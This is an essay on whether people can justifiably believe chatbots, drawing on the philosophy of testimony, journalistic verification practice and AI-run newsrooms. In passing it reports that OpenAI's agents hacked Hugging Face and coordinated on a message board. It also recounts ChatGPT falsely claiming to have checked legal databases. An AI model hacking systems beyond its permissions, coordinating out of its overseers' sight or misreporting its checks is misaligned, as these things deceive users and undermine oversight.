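Thomas Reid, a contemporary and critic of Hume, thought that people start out believing others without any track record to go on. His *Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), which appears in *The Philosophy of Reid*, describes two complementary natural tendencies. The principle of veracity is a tendency to speak the truth, and Reid thought that even the greatest liars tell the truth a hundred times for every lie. The principle of credulity is a tendency to believe what others say.

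Reid's evidence for credulity is that children believe everything they are told until they meet with deceit, and become more careful as they grow up. If trust came from experience, as Hume believed, the most experienced people would be the most trusting. Reid adds that people with no inclination to believe would have to examine every claim before accepting it, and most of them could not find reasons for a thousandth of what they hear. Speakers could not solve this problem by promising to be honest, because a hearer who relies on the promise already assumes they are honest.

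A critic can accept all this as psychology and still ask why it justifies anyone in believing what they are told. People are also naturally inclined to see patterns in random numbers, and that doesn't make the patterns real. Reid's answer depends on both principles. Believing others is a good way to learn the truth because others are inclined to tell it, and Reid credited God with matching the two inclinations.

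Users are inclined to believe a chatbot's fluent sentences, but the model may have no matching inclination to tell the truth, since any it has comes from training rather than nature. Training may produce a strong one, because most of the people who wrote the training text were presumably trying to tell the truth, and developers can reward accurate answers. But Reid's principle connects a speaker's words with the speaker's thoughts on each occasion, whereas a model that has learned from true sentences can combine parts of them into a false one. Testing is needed to show whether training has given a model anything as dependable as the human instinct, and the results may differ between models and subjects. So even if individual users are entitled to believe a chatbot by default, somebody has to find out where it is safe for them to do so.

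### Burge on rational sources

Tyler Burge tried to base the default on the nature of reason, which would allow it to cover speakers who are not human. His Acceptance Principle, which Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, examines in detail, holds that people may accept any claim that they understand and that a speaker presents as true, unless they have stronger reasons not to. Burge supports it with a short argument:

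1. An intelligible statement is a sign of a rational source.
2. A rational source is a sign of truth.
3. So an intelligible statement is a sign of truth.

Any of these signs can mislead in a particular case, and Burge meant the principle only as a starting point. He wondered, with some exaggeration, whether it could ever be the last word for anyone over the age of eleven.

Step 2 looks doubtful because rational people sometimes have good reasons to lie. Burge replied that one function of reason is to present the truth regardless of anyone's private interests, so liars act against part of their own rationality. Graham accepts this for belief. If two scientists are competing for a prize that depends on an experiment's outcome, they ought to draw the same conclusion from the results, whoever wins. But he doesn't think it follows that reason also has the function of informing other people. Speaking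 is an action, and someone who lies to prevent a great harm need not be irrational in any respect. He adds that things can have functions they rarely perform. For example, very few sperm fertilise eggs, although that is their function.

Burge gave up part of his original position for a different reason. In 1993 he held that what people learn from testimony can sometimes be justified without depending on sense experience. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* reports that he came to regard this as a large mistake, because a hearer has to perceive the words first. He kept the Acceptance Principle and still held that hearers don't have to infer that a speaker is reliable before believing them.

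The argument is supposed to work for any rational source, including, as Graham puts it, a Martian or an intelligent blob. Burge also wrote about machines in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998), which Graham (2018) lists in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori* among the papers on understanding and believing others. The argument seems to fit a theorem-proving program well, because its output is intelligible and rational people designed it so that each line would follow from earlier ones. If the program works as they intended, a mathematician who accepts its result is relying on their reasoning.

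A language model is a harder case. It produces intelligible sentences because it learned from sentences by rational people, but none of those people may have considered the user's question. Even if the model is itself a rational source, as a defender of Burge could say, good reasoning is only what Alvin Goldman calls conditionally reliable, meaning that it leads to true conclusions if it starts from true beliefs. Graham uses this point against Burge's account of human testimony. Much of what people say starts from what they have seen, so their testimony is reliable only if their perception is, and Burge came to accept that the nature of perception does not guarantee this. A language model could likewise reason faultlessly and still reach a false conclusion because it started from yesterday's figure for the lead in the sample.

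Alternatively, the rational sources could be the people who wrote the training text, and the model would pass on their work. Hila (2024) argues in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* that models can reliably transmit information that other people have justified, even though the models don't reflectively grasp the justification. That would support believing a model by default wherever it transmits reliably, but hearers can't tell where that is just because the output is intelligible. Hila also worries that people who get correct answers this way will stop trying to understand the reasons for them. Fewer people would then do the work that makes the information worth transmitting.

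Burge holds that people's entitlement to believe what they hear depends on how reliable such beliefs are in normal conditions. Graham takes these to be the conditions in which the human ability to understand speech evolved and in which people learned their own language. For nearly all adults today, those conditions included no chatbots. Hearers keep this entitlement if they leave normal conditions without noticing, but lose it if they have good reason to think that conditions have changed. So a reader who mistakes a machine-written article for a journalist's work may be entitled to believe it, while a reader who sees the label "written by AI" needs some further reason. Children who learn to talk partly from machines may be different, since chatbots will be part of the conditions in which they learned their language.

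### Gullibility and standing defeaters

Critics of anti-reductionism say that it permits gullibility. Jennifer Lackey imagines someone who sees aliens drop a notebook written in what appears to be English. According to the notebook, hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no particular reason to doubt this, but also has no idea whether aliens use these words as people do or tell the truth in notebooks, so Lackey thinks believing it would be irrational. Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson, who defend a default entitlement to believe speakers, require hearers to watch for defeaters, so that they would notice if something were wrong.

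Someone who knows that a chatbot makes mistakes may have a reason to doubt its answers before asking it anything. This reason can be a standing defeater, which applies to every answer of a certain kind, however sensible an answer looks.

Not every known error rate is high enough to defeat a hearer's entitlement to believe. People make mistakes too, and if a 1% error rate were enough, hearers would be entitled to believe hardly any testimony. A user who knows that the system in the example gets 99% of settled facts right has better grounds for believing it than the visitor has for believing the stranger.

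The 41% error rate on breaking news does weaken a user's justification for believing an answer, though it doesn't neatly fit the usual definition of a defeater. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a defeater as indicating that the testimony is false or unlikely to be true, and an answer with a 59% chance of being right is still more likely to be true than false. But if the system says that a bridge is open, few people would claim, on those odds, to know that it is. The user can reasonably lean towards the answer but should not be confident in it.

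A standing defeater matters much less if the user finds independent support. If the transport authority's website also lists the bridge as open, the system's error rate is less of a concern, unless the system copied its answer from an out-of-date page on that site. A general notice that a chatbot can make mistakes is less useful than a specific error rate. The notice applies equally to answers that are right 99% of the time and those that are right 59% of the time, so it does not help users decide which to check.

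Companies may have test results that their users have never seen. A story of Lackey's appears to support the view that these results can't affect what the users are justified in believing. An eye doctor tells Persia that her eye drops will make her sight unreliable for three hours. He is wrong, but she has no way of knowing this. She ignores him, sees a badger in the car park, and later tells her friend Fred about it. Lackey argues that Persia is not justified in believing there was a badger, because of the doctor's warning, but that Fred can learn about it from her because he has never heard the warning.

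The story does little to excuse a company that withholds its chatbot's bad test results. Persia's eyes worked perfectly well, but the chatbot really is unreliable on the questions it failed. Its users are in the position Fred would have been in if the doctor had been right.

### What the speaker and the hearer must each contribute

Lackey's own view combines elements of reductionism and anti-reductionism. The hearer needs some reasons for relying on the speaker, but they only have to be good enough that the reliance isn't irrational. The speaker must also actually be reliable. The visitor in the foreign city needs only very modest reasons, and whether the visitor is entitled to believe the stranger then depends on whether the stranger knows his way around.

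To show that a reliable speaker isn't enough, Lackey describes Quinn, who is so infatuated with his friend Kevin that he believes everything Kevin says. Kevin truthfully tells him that he is moving to Brooklyn. Quinn would have believed this even with massive evidence that Kevin was lying, so Lackey denies that he knows it. Someone who accepts whatever a chatbot says has the same problem, even if the chatbot is reliable and the answer is right.

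On Lackey's view, even a careful user can be unjustified in believing a model's answer. Suppose a company is secretly testing two versions of its model, one reliable and one not, and two users with the same evidence ask the same question. Only the user who gets the reliable version is justified. The objection that this is unfair is mainly about blame, and neither user is at fault, since neither could have told the difference. But the first user was better placed to learn the truth, and the company was responsible for that.

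Fricker has proposed that adults need positive reasons to believe a speaker but young children do not. This exemption makes sense for a child listening to her parents, who generally want her to learn the truth, but less sense for a four-year-old with a talking toy that runs on a language model. It would entitle her to believe whatever the toy says until she had a reason not to. The exemption seems to work only if adults have already chosen the child's sources with some care.

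Adults also leave much of the checking to others. Álvarez and Espinosa (2024), in *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios*, draw on Goldberg's work to explain why this can be reasonable. When members of a community hold informants to shared standards, hearers may legitimately expect informants to meet those standards. A biologist who reads a chemist's paper can't repeat the experiments, but knows that a chemist who invented the results would risk disgrace.

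Álvarez and Espinosa conclude that people can rely on machines but can't trust them, because machines are not subject to the norms that govern human speakers. That is true of the machine, but a community can still criticise the company that runs it or stop using its products.

A more practical difficulty is that other people rarely see what a chatbot says. If a newspaper gets a name wrong, thousands of people read the same sentence, and one of them probably knows the person. A chatbot answers one user, who asked because they didn't know. The community can police published test results and wrong answers that users post, but most errors will never reach anyone who could recognise them.

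### Five familiar methods and a sixth

Magnus starts from an undemanding kind of trust, such as believing an online shop's website without checking when it says a product is out of stock. He asks whether a chatbot could deserve even that much, and considers five ways people judge claims they find online: the authority of the source, the style, the plausibility of the content, spot-checks, and comparison with other sources. He concludes that all five work badly for chatbots, at least as grounds for belief. His main example comes from conversations with ChatGPT 3.5 in 2023, and some parts of his argument hold up better today than others.

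The most dated part of Magnus's argument is his claim that a chatbot can't be an authority because it has a model of how people talk and no independent connection to the world they talk about. He mentions two lawyers who were fined in 2023 for citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. When one of them asked whether the cases were real, ChatGPT replied that it had double-checked them in legal databases, which it couldn't search. A system that can search a legal database could make that check, and a log of its searches would show whether it had. Its answer would then be much like the shop's notice, which people believe because the website is connected to the stock records.

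Style fails because fluency no longer indicates expertise. Plausibility still helps people reject absurd answers. Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a name that only a handful of philosophy papers use, and it credited the thesis to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Anyone can see from the name that Popper and Lewis don't belong there. When a person sincerely asserts something plausible, that can be enough reason to believe it, especially if little is at stake. Magnus argues that this doesn't work for chatbots, because they don't distinguish assertion from conjecture. Newer models may do better if they express more doubt where they are more often wrong, which testers can measure.

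Spot-checking, which Magnus calls calibration, means testing a source on things the reader already knows and trusting it on the rest if it does well. This is reasonable with an ordinary source, because it would be a coincidence if the source's knowledge ran out exactly where the reader's did. But ChatGPT could give fairly good answers about inductive risk, a widely discussed topic, and terrible ones about the closely related James–Rudner–Douglas thesis. When asked about the thesis on its own, it replied that it had no information. When questions about inductive risk came first, they seemed to confirm its competence but also led it to invent an answer about the thesis.

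The coincidence may not be so unlikely for a chatbot. Readers and models both tend to know most about subjects on which people have written a great deal, so they often have the same gaps. A better spot-check may therefore be to start a fresh conversation and ask obscure questions as close as possible to the one that matters.

Comparing several chatbots adds little if they make the same mistakes. Magnus asks why anyone who will also consult traditional sources should use a chatbot at all. One answer is that checking a claim is often much quicker than finding it. A lawyer might spend a day looking for a relevant case but only five minutes confirming that a suggested one exists.

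Even independent sources can agree in a misleading way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two detectives who each say that exactly one person stole the curry. One believes it was Steph, and the other believes it was Seth. An AI summary could accurately report that both detectives believe there was a single thief, but leave out the disagreement that should make readers question that conclusion.

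Published error rates provide a sixth method. Magnus thought a single accuracy figure for chatbots would make no sense, since accuracy depends on the product, the version, the topic and the wording of the question. Testers have partly addressed this by publishing error rates for named versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, sometimes with separate figures for different subjects. As Magnus says, a figure for ChatGPT implies nothing about Gemini, but a Gemini user can look for Gemini's own figure. Published rates do not remove his worries about wording and unannounced changes, and they don't help with untested topics. He was right that a single overall figure is a poor guide, but his examples don't show that more specific figures would also be poor guides.

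Magnus does not claim to have proved that chatbots can't be trusted, since people might combine the methods or find others. He compares the worries about chatbots with earlier ones about Wikipedia. Those faded partly because people got used to Wikipedia and partly because it changed its policies to make misinformation harder to introduce. He doubts that chatbot companies could make comparable changes, or would want to.

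### Deciding about the next answer

Suppose a user of the system in the worked example knows its test results and asks it at what temperature ethanol boils and whether a bridge is open after this morning's earthquake. A local reductionist would tell her to believe the answer about ethanol because the system answered 99% of such questions correctly in testing. An anti-reductionist would agree because the user has no defeater, and Lackey would agree because the user has adequate reasons and the system is reliable. All three would tell her to check with the transport authority about the bridge before she sets off. The reductionist's reason would be the system's 59% record on such questions, the anti-reductionist's would be that the user already has a defeater, and Lackey's would be that the system is unreliable on such questions.

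Reductionists and anti-reductionists would disagree more about someone who has never used a chatbot and knows nothing about its record. A strict reductionist would say this person isn't justified in believing even the answer about ethanol, while some anti-reductionists would say they are. The disagreement has limited practical importance, because people who keep using a chatbot soon get some evidence of how reliable it is. It matters more whether that evidence concerns the kind of question they are about to ask.

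An answer can be useful even if nobody is entitled to believe it. Álvarez and Espinosa mention a boy with chronic pain who had seen 17 doctors and received an accurate diagnosis only after his mother entered his medical records into ChatGPT. That so many doctors had failed suggests his case was difficult, so success on routine medical questions would have been weak evidence that ChatGPT could solve it. But his mother could use the suggestion without taking ChatGPT's word for it, because she only needed to find it plausible enough to ask a specialist to examine her son for that condition.

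## How does human reporting become reliable?

The mother who got a diagnosis from ChatGPT still needed a specialist to examine her son, and newspapers should check tips in much the same way. Suppose a parent phones a local reporter to say that the drinking water at a primary school contains dangerous amounts of lead, and that the head teacher has known since March. The reporter could write a confident article from the call alone. Readers have far better reason to believe the article if she first spends two weeks checking the claim, and if she and her newspaper would face consequences for getting it wrong.

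Journalists' codes of conduct require them to check their information. For example, *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) cites the code of the US Society of Professional Journalists, which requires members to test information from every source. According to *Accuracy in Journalism*, most codes and textbooks offer at best a few general remarks on how to do this. Careful reporters nevertheless take roughly the same steps, each of which guards against a different mistake.

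### Getting to the facts, or to someone who knows them

The reporter starts by gathering evidence as directly as she can. She can visit the school, see which taps the children use, and send a water sample to a laboratory. If the lead is only in an outside tap that nobody drinks from, she will find out this way. First-hand access protects her against unfounded rumours and details that have changed in the retelling.

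A visit won't show the reporter what the head teacher knew in March, so she depends on other people for that. She asks the parent how he knows. He may have seen a letter from the laboratory, heard about it from the caretaker, or guessed from notices on the taps. Honest people often state hearsay and guesses as facts, and a reporter who doesn't ask how they know will print them as facts.

Godler and Reich (2017), in *Journalistic evidence*, studied how reporters had checked 847 Israeli news items and concluded that reporters systematically use "evidence of evidence", or evidence about how good a source's own evidence is. *Fact-checking, False Balance and 'Fake News'*, a chapter on verification in political reporting, describes the kinds they distinguish. Procedural evidence is about how the source found out, social evidence is about the source's position or qualifications, and psychological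 evidence is about signs of insincerity, such as evasive or contradictory answers. Procedural evidence is probably the most useful, because it gives the reporter something new to check. For example, if a parent heard about the lead from the caretaker, the reporter can call the caretaker.

### What a second source adds

A second source guards against the first one's mistakes and lies, but only if the second would not repeat them. Suppose a reporter receives 10,000 tips, and 20% of them are true. Each source she consults confirms a tip 90% of the time if it is true and 10% of the time if it is false.

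| Who reports the claim | True tips | False tips | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody yet | 2,000 | 8,000 | 20% |
| One source | 1,800 | 800 | 69% |
| Two independent sources | 1,620 | 80 | 95% |
| Three independent sources | 1,458 | 8 | 99.5% |
| Three outlets copying one source | 1,800 | 800 | 69% |

If the odds that a tip is true start at 1 to 4, and an independent source is nine times as likely to report a true claim as a false one, then each independent source that reports the tip multiplies the odds by 9. After *n* such sources, the odds are 9ⁿ to 4. An outlet that copies the story leaves the odds unchanged, because it would have printed the same story whether or not it was true.

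Asking a second independent source can also lower the chance that the claim is true. If that source does not report the claim, the chance falls from 69% back to 20%. A reporter who stops after one confirmation could miss this evidence.

Many sources are partly independent. If the second source repeats the first source half the time and otherwise finds out separately, their agreement raises the chance that the claim is true to about 80%, rather than the 95% it would reach if they were fully independent. Even a small risk of shared origins matters once several people agree. A 5% chance that all three sources heard the story from the same person lowers the chance that the claim is true from 99.5% to about 97%, and adding a fourth source with the same risk barely raises it. At that point the reporter would do better to ask her three sources where they heard the story than to look for a fourth.

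Two people who have never met can share an error too, for instance if both misread the same notice on a tap. Newspapers often copy each other's material openly. Porlezza and colleagues describe research by Barbara Baerns, who found that about 90% of the news that agencies supplied was correct, and that newspapers multiplied the errors in the rest by printing them uncorrected.

### Documents, replies and fact-checkers

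Documents guard against bad memory and exaggeration. If the laboratory's letter is dated May, the head teacher can't have learned of the lead from it in March. A letter written before the dispute began is also harder to slant toward either side. Documents can still be wrong, for example if the laboratory's instrument had drifted, so the reporter may need to ask how the laboratory got its figure.

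She then puts the claim to the head teacher, with the date, the taps and the amount of lead. This step guards against missing context as well as error. A bare denial would tell her little, since guilty people deny things too. If guilty head teachers deny such a claim 90% of the time and innocent ones always do, a denial lowers the chance that the claim is true only from 69% to 67%. But a head teacher who knows exactly what the newspaper plans to print might produce a plumber's invoice from the day after the letter arrived, which the reporter can check.

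A reporter who has spent two weeks on a story may want it to be true. A fact-checker with no stake in it can go back to her notes and sources to look for what she misread or assumed. US newsmagazines created this job in the 1920s and 1930s, according to Graves and Amazeen's *Fact-Checking as Idea and Practice in Journalism*. Newspapers typically leave the work to reporters and editors.

### What the reader can see

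Attribution prevents readers from mistaking one person's claim for something the newspaper has established. "The caretaker said that the head teacher knew in March" is a weaker claim than "The head teacher knew in March", but it may be all the reporter can confirm. Attribution also lets readers of two articles notice that both depend on the same caretaker. It has become more important as journalists reuse more published material, a shift that *Making Sources Visible* examines in newspapers and digital newsrooms.

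Julia Angwin, who founded the news outlet Proof News, describes an "ingredients label" that gives each story's hypothesis, sample size and limitations in The Journalist's Resource's *Proof News founder Julia Angwin on trust in journalism*. She thinks all reporters have biases, so readers should judge whether the process was rigorous enough to overcome them.

Some errors will get through all of this, and readers who know better may spot them. If a newspaper attaches a correction to the article, it stops misleading new readers. It can also learn how the mistake happened, though it may not share what it learns. In a study by Michael Bugeja and Jane Peterson, described in The Wilson Quarterly's *Forget the Error*, only 30% of corrections specified when the error had happened, and very few described how.

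### "A Rape on Campus"

In November 2014 *Rolling Stone* published "A Rape on Campus", in which Sabrina Rubin Erdely reported that seven men had raped a first-year student, whom she called Jackie, at a University of Virginia fraternity. The magazine effectively retracted the account 16 days later. The following March, after a four-month investigation, the local police announced that they had found no substantive basis for it.

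*Rolling Stone* had meanwhile approached Columbia Journalism School about a review. Columbia Journalism Review's *How Columbia Journalism School conducted this investigation* explains that the reviewers took no payment, chose their own questions, and had access to Erdely's reporting records and drafts. Their report, published by Columbia Journalism Review as *Rolling Stone's investigation*, identified three routine checks that would very likely have kept the magazine out of trouble.

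The first was to call three friends whom Jackie said she had met just after the attack. According to Jackie, two of them had worried that reporting a rape would ruin their social lives. She told Erdely that the third, Ryan, had angrily refused to be interviewed, and the magazine printed his supposed refusal. Ryan Duffin told the reviewers that this conversation never took place. The friends also remembered Jackie saying her date that night was a student in her chemistry class, but she told Erdely he was a lifeguard. All three would have talked to Erdely. Erdely said later that if she had heard Duffin's answer, she would have switched to other cases at once.

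The second was to give the fraternity the details. Erdely told its officers that she knew of gang rape allegations and asked them to comment, but left out the date, the party and the lifeguard. After publication, the fraternity examined its bank records, social media archives and membership lists. It reported that it had held no party on that date and that none of its members had worked as a lifeguard.

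The third was to find the lifeguard. Jackie would not give his surname, and shortly before the deadline the editors agreed to stop looking and call him "Drew", without having confirmed that he existed. A lifeguard with the first name Jackie used did work at the pool, but he did not belong to the fraternity, and the police found nothing linking him to an assault.

The evidence that had made the story seem well supported all came from Jackie. A university employee had introduced her to Erdely and had mentioned her allegations to a Senate committee. A former suitemate confirmed that, four months after the alleged attack, Jackie had told her of a gang rape. The university was looking into the fraternity, and there were reports of two more victims, but everything anyone knew about those two women also came from Jackie. The suitemate's memory showed that Jackie had not invented the story for the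 magazine, but it could not show that the story was true, because the suitemate knew only what Jackie had told her.

The other safeguards failed too. The fact-checker spent more than four hours on the phone with Jackie, who corrected small details and described the scene vividly, and the checker had no doubts afterward. The call tested whether Jackie's account was consistent, but false accounts can be consistent. The checker noticed that the report of Ryan's refusal came from Jackie, and asked whether anyone could confirm it with him. The editors decided to leave it as it was, and she did not raise the matter with the head of her department. An editor also cut a sentence telling readers that Jackie had refused to give the lifeguard's full name. Will Dana, the managing editor, said he had trusted fact-checking to resolve any gaps.

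Erdely had good reason to take Jackie seriously at the start. The reviewers cite research estimating that 2% to 8% of rape allegations are false. But that general rate could not confirm the date, the fraternity or the words of three friends that the magazine printed.

*Rolling Stone*'s editors concluded that they had been too deferential to someone they believed was a rape survivor. The reviewers found this explanation inadequate, because Jackie never asked Erdely to avoid contacting the friends or to withhold details from the fraternity. In PressThink's *Rolling Stone's "A Rape on Campus"* (2015), the press critic Jay Rosen traced the failure to an earlier decision to choose a narrative first and then look for a case to fit it. Erdely's notes support him, since she told the university employee who later introduced her to Jackie that she was looking for a single case emblematic of campus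 life. Rosen's explanation is compatible with the reviewers', because a reporter who already knows what the story will be has less reason to make a call that might undermine it.

### What reporters check, and why

Erdely began to doubt the story a week after publication, when Jackie finally gave her a name for the lifeguard and wasn't sure how to spell it. Ivor Shapiro and colleagues interviewed 28 Canadian journalists, half of them recent award winners, about how they had checked particular articles. Nearly all of them asked sources to spell their names, but they seldom checked what sources told them about their own lives (Poynter, 2013). They usually didn't check reconstructed dialogue either, unless it was extremely controversial or possibly libellous (Hong, 2013). "A Rape on Campus" depended on one person's account of her own past and on dialogue she supplied.

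Shapiro and colleagues conclude that journalists check small facts that are easy to verify but are less strict about larger, less clear-cut claims unless these are defamatory. They acknowledge that they could not verify what the journalists told them. People asked about their own diligence are more likely to exaggerate it than understate it, so actual practice may be looser. Tom Rosenstiel, who with Bill Kovach called the essence of journalism "a discipline of verification", told Poynter that the study reinforced their argument. He said they had meant the phrase as a call for more rigour, because journalists aspire to accuracy but lack standard routines for achieving it.

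In 1972, the sociologist Gaye Tuchman gave a less flattering account of such routines, calling objectivity a "strategic ritual" that protects journalists from criticism. A reporter who quotes a minister accurately can't easily be accused of bias, and if the minister's claim is false, the minister is to blame. Adding an opponent's reply makes the article look balanced without establishing who is right. Shapiro and colleagues applied Tuchman's phrase to verification itself.

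Other research fits her account. *The When, Why, How and So-What of Verifications* (Barnoy and Reich, 2019) compared news items that Israeli reporters had verified with items they had not. It found that reporters verify mainly when they see a risk or an opportunity for themselves, and otherwise rely on sources unless they find a reason for doubt. *Fact-checking, False Balance and 'Fake News'* describes a 2008 study by Justin Lewis and colleagues of British news stories that came wholly or mainly from press releases and news agencies. The press visibly tried to verify the material or put it in context in only half of these cases, and did so meaningfully in fewer than one in five. Dutch journalists in another study believed that highly placed sources had no reason to lie and too much to lose if they did.

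A check can work whatever the reporter's motive. A reporter who calls the head teacher only because she fears a lawsuit will still hear about the plumber's invoice. Tuchman's criticism is strongest when the steps that protect a reporter differ from those that would establish the truth. An exact quotation protects the reporter even if what it says is false, while searching for the minister's evidence takes a day and may annoy the minister. Reporters will therefore tend to check what they expect to be blamed for, so the reliability of their work depends partly on whether they expect blame for the errors that harm readers.

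### How often newspapers are wrong

In 1936 Mitchell Charnley clipped articles from three US newspapers and asked the people cited in them to look for mistakes. They found errors in 46% of the stories. Researchers have repeated his method many times since, and the studies that Stray lists found errors in 41% to 61% of stories. The 61% comes from the largest of them, by Scott Maier and Philip Meyer. Porlezza and Russ-Mohl explain that this figure includes subjective errors, such as a sensational tone or a missing fact. Nearly half of the stories in that study contained a factual error.

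Maier then checked how often ten of the newspapers corrected factual errors. Slate reports that people cited in 1,220 stories had found 2,615 such errors. The newspapers published corrections for 23 of those stories, or just under 2%. Many of the errors never came to the newspapers' attention, because only about one person in ten reported them, according to NewsWatch's *Almost 98 per cent of errors in US newspapers go uncorrected* (2007). But complaining made little difference. In Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk*, Maier writes that complaints about 130 stories produced four corrections, a rate of about 3%. The rate for the other stories was 1.7%.

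These figures are in tension with how journalists see their own work. One of Shapiro's interviewees called quotes "sacrosanct", yet sources said they had been misquoted in 21% of the US stories, the most common factual error. Sources also found misspellings in 10%, although nearly all the journalists Shapiro interviewed asked for spellings. The comparison is rough because the two studies covered different countries and years.

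Most of the errors were small. People in the US study rated factual errors at 2.8 on average, on a scale from 1 (minor) to 7 (major). People can also be wrong about what counts as an error. Tillinghast found in *Source Control and Evaluation of Newspaper Inaccuracies* that some judge even factual matters by their own idea of what ought to be. Researchers in an Irish study avoided this problem by checking 54 newspaper items themselves, and found that 29 of them contained at least one error.

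The share of stories with errors also sounds worse than the share of statements that are wrong. Stories in the largest US study averaged 1.36 errors each, counting subjective ones. If a typical story contains 40 checkable statements, about 3% of them were wrong. A comparison between newspapers and AI systems has to use the same measure for both, since a system that gets 3% of its statements wrong would also produce many long answers with at least one mistake.

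The surveys can also miss serious errors. Maier sent his questionnaires to the first witness or participant named in each story. For "A Rape on Campus" that would presumably have been Jackie, and her answers could not have revealed a problem with her own account. Respondents in the US study attributed errors to misinformation from the source in fewer than 1% of the flawed stories, but they would have had to blame themselves to do so.

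Correction counts can also mislead. The *New York Times* printed about one correction a day in 1982 and nine a day in 2004. Jack Shafer of Slate doubts that the paper had become nine times as careless, because by 2004 it was inviting complaints by email and a free phone line. A newspaper that prints no corrections probably makes errors and leaves them uncorrected.

Reporters have little to gain from admitting mistakes. Porlezza and colleagues compare them to players in a prisoners' dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly, although all would do better by cooperating. A reporter who corrects every error looks worse than a colleague who corrects none. In 2009, the *Washington Post*'s ombudsman found a backlog of hundreds of correction requests, some five years old, and observed that reporters and editors could neglect them with little consequence. Maier writes that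 error rates fall markedly when reporters recheck their work sentence by sentence, and when newsrooms hold them and their editors accountable for mistakes.

### Which steps need a person

A reporter, two editors, a fact-checker, the head of the checking department and a lawyer all worked on *Rolling Stone*'s "A Rape on Campus". But they had no evidence about the attack independent of Jackie, and the person who asked the right question about Ryan did not have the authority to hold the story until someone answered it.

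Several of the steps don't require a particular person. An instrument can measure lead in water, and anyone with access to the laboratory's letter can read its date. Working out whether three sources all depend on the caretaker requires a record of who told whom, and software may keep that record better than a busy reporter. Attribution also mostly requires an accurate record. Independence can be harder for people who work together, because they trust each other. Erdely's editor accepted her judgement that Jackie was credible largely because he had worked with Erdely for so long.

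A fact-checker needs to be unlikely to repeat the reporter's mistakes and able to stop publication, and a human fact-checker may meet neither requirement. The head teacher's reply is useful only if whoever receives it can follow it up and change the article. A newsroom can arrange that whether a person or a machine sends the questions.

Correction depends on whether errors have consequences for whoever can prevent the next one. Reporters can suffer shame or a damaged career, but Maier's figures suggest that they often don't. A publisher can also lose readers or pay damages in court, and it can change how it produces articles even if no individual reporter feels ashamed.

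The strongest case for using a human reporter is the interview with a reluctant witness. Kristen Lombardi spent a year and a half reporting on campus sexual assault for the Center for Public Integrity. She told the women she interviewed that she believed them, but would have to collect documents and talk to as many people as possible, including the accused. She let them choose the time, place and pace of the interviews, and was prepared to walk away if a woman wasn't ready. Frightened people decide whether to talk based partly on who is asking and what they think that person will do with the answer. AI-run newsrooms can telephone people like Ryan Duffin, who said he would have talked to a reporter, but a witness with more to fear may refuse to confide in a machine.

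## Can AI systems do original reporting?

Many journalists would say that AI systems can't do original reporting. A common reason, given in HeraldNet's *If AI ‘writers’ were human, they would have been fired*, is that the systems can't call experts and sources to gather new information. But some people now run newsrooms on the assumption that AI can do original reporting. *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* (Kahn, 2026), a Reuters Institute feature, cites a database of about 30 outlets that have built their editorial work around AI.

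Reporting combines several different tasks. To report on lead in a school's drinking water, someone has to notice that a parent's tip matters, find and read the laboratory's letter, test the taps, persuade the caretaker to talk, and judge whether he is telling the truth. An AI system might be very good at noticing which tips matter even if it could never judge whether the caretaker is telling the truth.

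### Noticing a story

In August 2026, OpenAI gave a surprise talk at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas, about an incident in which its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI revealed that the agents had discussed the attack on a message board. RuntimeWire, a US technology site whose writers are AI agents, had nobody at the talk but published this more than three hours before WIRED.

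In Gizmodo's *An AI-Powered News Site Scooped Human Journalists. Now What?*, Ryan Merket, who founded RuntimeWire in May, described how this happened. While scrolling through X, he saw that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had posted a photo containing a QR code for the conference's live captions. Merket captured a transcript and gave it to his agents before the talk ended. They compared it with official materials and existing records of the incident, then drafted, edited and fact-checked an article. The first version went online about six minutes after he sent the transcript. Kahn adds that Merket himself decided that the disclosure was newsworthy and that the public record was strong enough to support a story.

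So a person saw the photo, followed the code and recognised the news, and the agents sped up the work. Fast automated writing about a speech is not new either. According to Knowledge at Wharton, in 2017 the Chinese company Tencent used a program called Dreamwriter to publish an article about an executive's talk in Shanghai before he had left the stage.

The scoop is also a weak test of original reporting because OpenAI was announcing the facts to everyone. The reporters in the room heard the same words that Merket's agents read in the captions. The agents still had to decide which of those words mattered, and WIRED, which had just lost the race to publish, thought they had done this badly. In WIRED's view, the agents' article concentrated on the rogue agents rebuilding their message board, when the stranger fact was that the rogue agents had created one at all. But Ingram, who has written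 about technology for many years, found the article clear, comprehensive and better than many that people write (*A replay of the “are bloggers journalists?” debate but with AI*). Both judgements could be right, since a clear and comprehensive article can still emphasise the wrong fact.

RuntimeWire's ordinary output is better evidence. On most days the agents find the stories themselves by crawling court databases, company filings, web forums and social media. According to Merket's figures, which Ingram reports, the agents wrote 71,796 candidate stories in 11 weeks, about 930 a day, and the site published 1,627 of them. Merket usually reads a story first, but the AI editor can publish without him if the agents judge that the legal risk is low. The system is clearly selecting, since it rejects 98% of its drafts, but somebody would have to check a sample of the roughly 70,000 rejected drafts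 for news to find out whether it selects well.

An Italian outlet, Redazione Zero, leaves story selection entirely to AI. Every morning, two agents using models from Anthropic and OpenAI gather news independently, and automated checks filter what they find. The system then chooses and writes stories under a public editorial charter. Separate AI verifiers check the articles and can block publication, and a final agent writes an editorial explaining the day's choices. The publisher, Emilio Salmeri, sets the rules but does not review or approve any story before publication.

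Abu-Fadel's *AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents are already publishing news* (2026), which an AI system drafted and a human editor revised, reports four corrections at Redazione Zero, including one for a misinterpreted fact-check. As with newspapers, few corrections doesn't necessarily mean few mistakes. The charter also rules out crime and court stories and limits health coverage, so the system avoids many of the subjects where mistakes would do the most harm. Because its agents start by gathering news, most of what it publishes presumably relays existing reporting. Using models from two companies doesn't prevent errors if both models read the same wrong article.

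### Searching records and reading documents

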